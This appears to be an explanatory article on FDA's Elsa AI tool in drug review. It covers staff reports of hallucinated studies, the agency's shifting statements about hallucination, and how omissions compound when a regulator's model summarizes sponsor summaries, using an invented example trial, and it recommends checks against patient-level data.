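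The reported errors come mostly from staff accounts. Three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said that anything staff didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. A health department spokesperson said CNN had taken FDA's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa.

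*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that other staff found the tool accurate and helpful, while some said it could give wrong answers. None of these accounts gives an error rate, and they describe early versions of Elsa. FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026).

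The agency's replies about whether Elsa can hallucinate were not always consistent. In June 2025, Jeremy Walsh, then FDA's chief AI officer, said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. Walsh later told Regulatory Focus (2025) that this applied only when staff used Elsa with document libraries, and that otherwise it could hallucinate like any other language model. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Walsh also acknowledged to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate.

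Requiring a model to cite its sources does not justify the first claim, because the model can cite a real document and misstate its contents. The citations also don't reveal a trial that the summary leaves out.

It is also unclear how much Elsa affects decisions on drugs. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Makary said Elsa would revolutionize approvals, but later told CNN that most staff used it for tasks such as finding studies and summarizing meetings. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that staff probably do not use it for final decisions. FDA says its experts verify the inputs, the analysis and the use of the outputs, but it has not published how often they find mistakes.

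Fakhouri wants FDA to reveal more about how reviewers use AI, partly so that sponsors can include data labels that help both the reviewer and the AI assistant. Clear labels would make it easier for Elsa to read tables correctly. But if sponsors knew in detail how Elsa selected and ranked passages, they could write summaries that placed favorable results where it would select them. FDA could reduce that risk by publishing its preferred data format without revealing everything about how Elsa searches.

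In September 2024, EMA and the EU's national medicines agencies issued principles advising staff who use language models to think critically about the output and cross-check it.

### A summary of a summary

When Elsa summarizes a document that another model drafted, it can be faithful to that document and still mislead the reviewer. The deaths in the invented trial could change like this:

| Document | How it reports the deaths |
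|---|---|
| Table | Drug 6 of 400, placebo 2 of 400 |
| CSR | "Deaths were infrequent (6 on the drug and 2 on placebo)." |
| Clinical Summary | "Deaths were infrequent in both groups." |
| Reviewer's AI summary | "The sponsor reported no imbalance in deaths." |

Each sentence is defensible if the checker has only the preceding document. The last sentence has a valid citation, because the Clinical Summary reports no imbalance. The reviewer should know about the extra deaths, even though chance could explain them.

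Omissions also accumulate. Suppose a sponsor's document reports 95% of 200 required findings, and a reviewer's tool keeps 90% of the findings in that document. The reviewer's summary will contain 200 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 171 findings and omit 29, including ten that the tool can't recover because the sponsor's document left them out.

Suppose instead that the reviewer's tool works from the original tables and misses 10% of the findings. If the omissions in the two summaries are independent, we would expect 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1 finding to be missing from both. The reviewer would still have to compare the summaries, but could now use the second to check the first.

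If FDA and a sponsor both used language models, their omissions would probably not be independent. In the test on orthopedic studies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro often failed on the same details, although different companies made them. If FDA and the sponsor used the same model, their omissions might overlap even more.

Athni warns that errors in retrieval or synthesis could spread through FDA's review process now that Elsa has access to much of the agency's data. Reviewers who rely on summaries may also lose practice at reading the evidence themselves. These are predictions, and nobody appears to have published a test that tracks findings as a sponsor's model and then a regulator's model summarize them. Staffing is a more immediate concern. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, and an agency with fewer reviewers has less time to check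 what a model left out.

### What the patient data can reveal

Reviewers can avoid much of this risk by checking the trial data themselves. FDA generally requires sponsors to submit these data in a standard electronic format, with separate records for each patient. Reviewers can use these records to count every patient with raised liver enzymes, without relying on the investigators' terms or the CSR.

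US rules also require the original case report forms for every patient who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. A reviewer can compare these forms with the safety narratives and notice if a draft left out a restart date. But the rule does not automatically cover patients recorded as leaving because the drug did not work. In Study 329, such patients could also go without narratives. FDA can request more forms, but a reviewer first needs a reason to ask for them.

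EMA has traditionally relied more on the sponsor's reports and analyses. In 2022 it began a pilot to test how much patient-level data would improve its assessments. Without those data, an assessor can still compare a summary with the full clinical study report and its tables. That is enough to find a missing group of deaths, but not always enough to count patients who appear under several adverse event terms.

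Reanalyzing patient-level data won't correct the record if a site never recorded an event, or if a coder chose a misleading term and the dataset lacks the investigator's original words. Reviewers also can't reanalyze everything, so they have to choose among thousands of possible questions, and the sponsor's summaries influence that choice. Running a standard set of searches for deaths, liver injury and other serious harms before anyone reads the summaries would make that choice less dependent on how the sponsor presents those harms.
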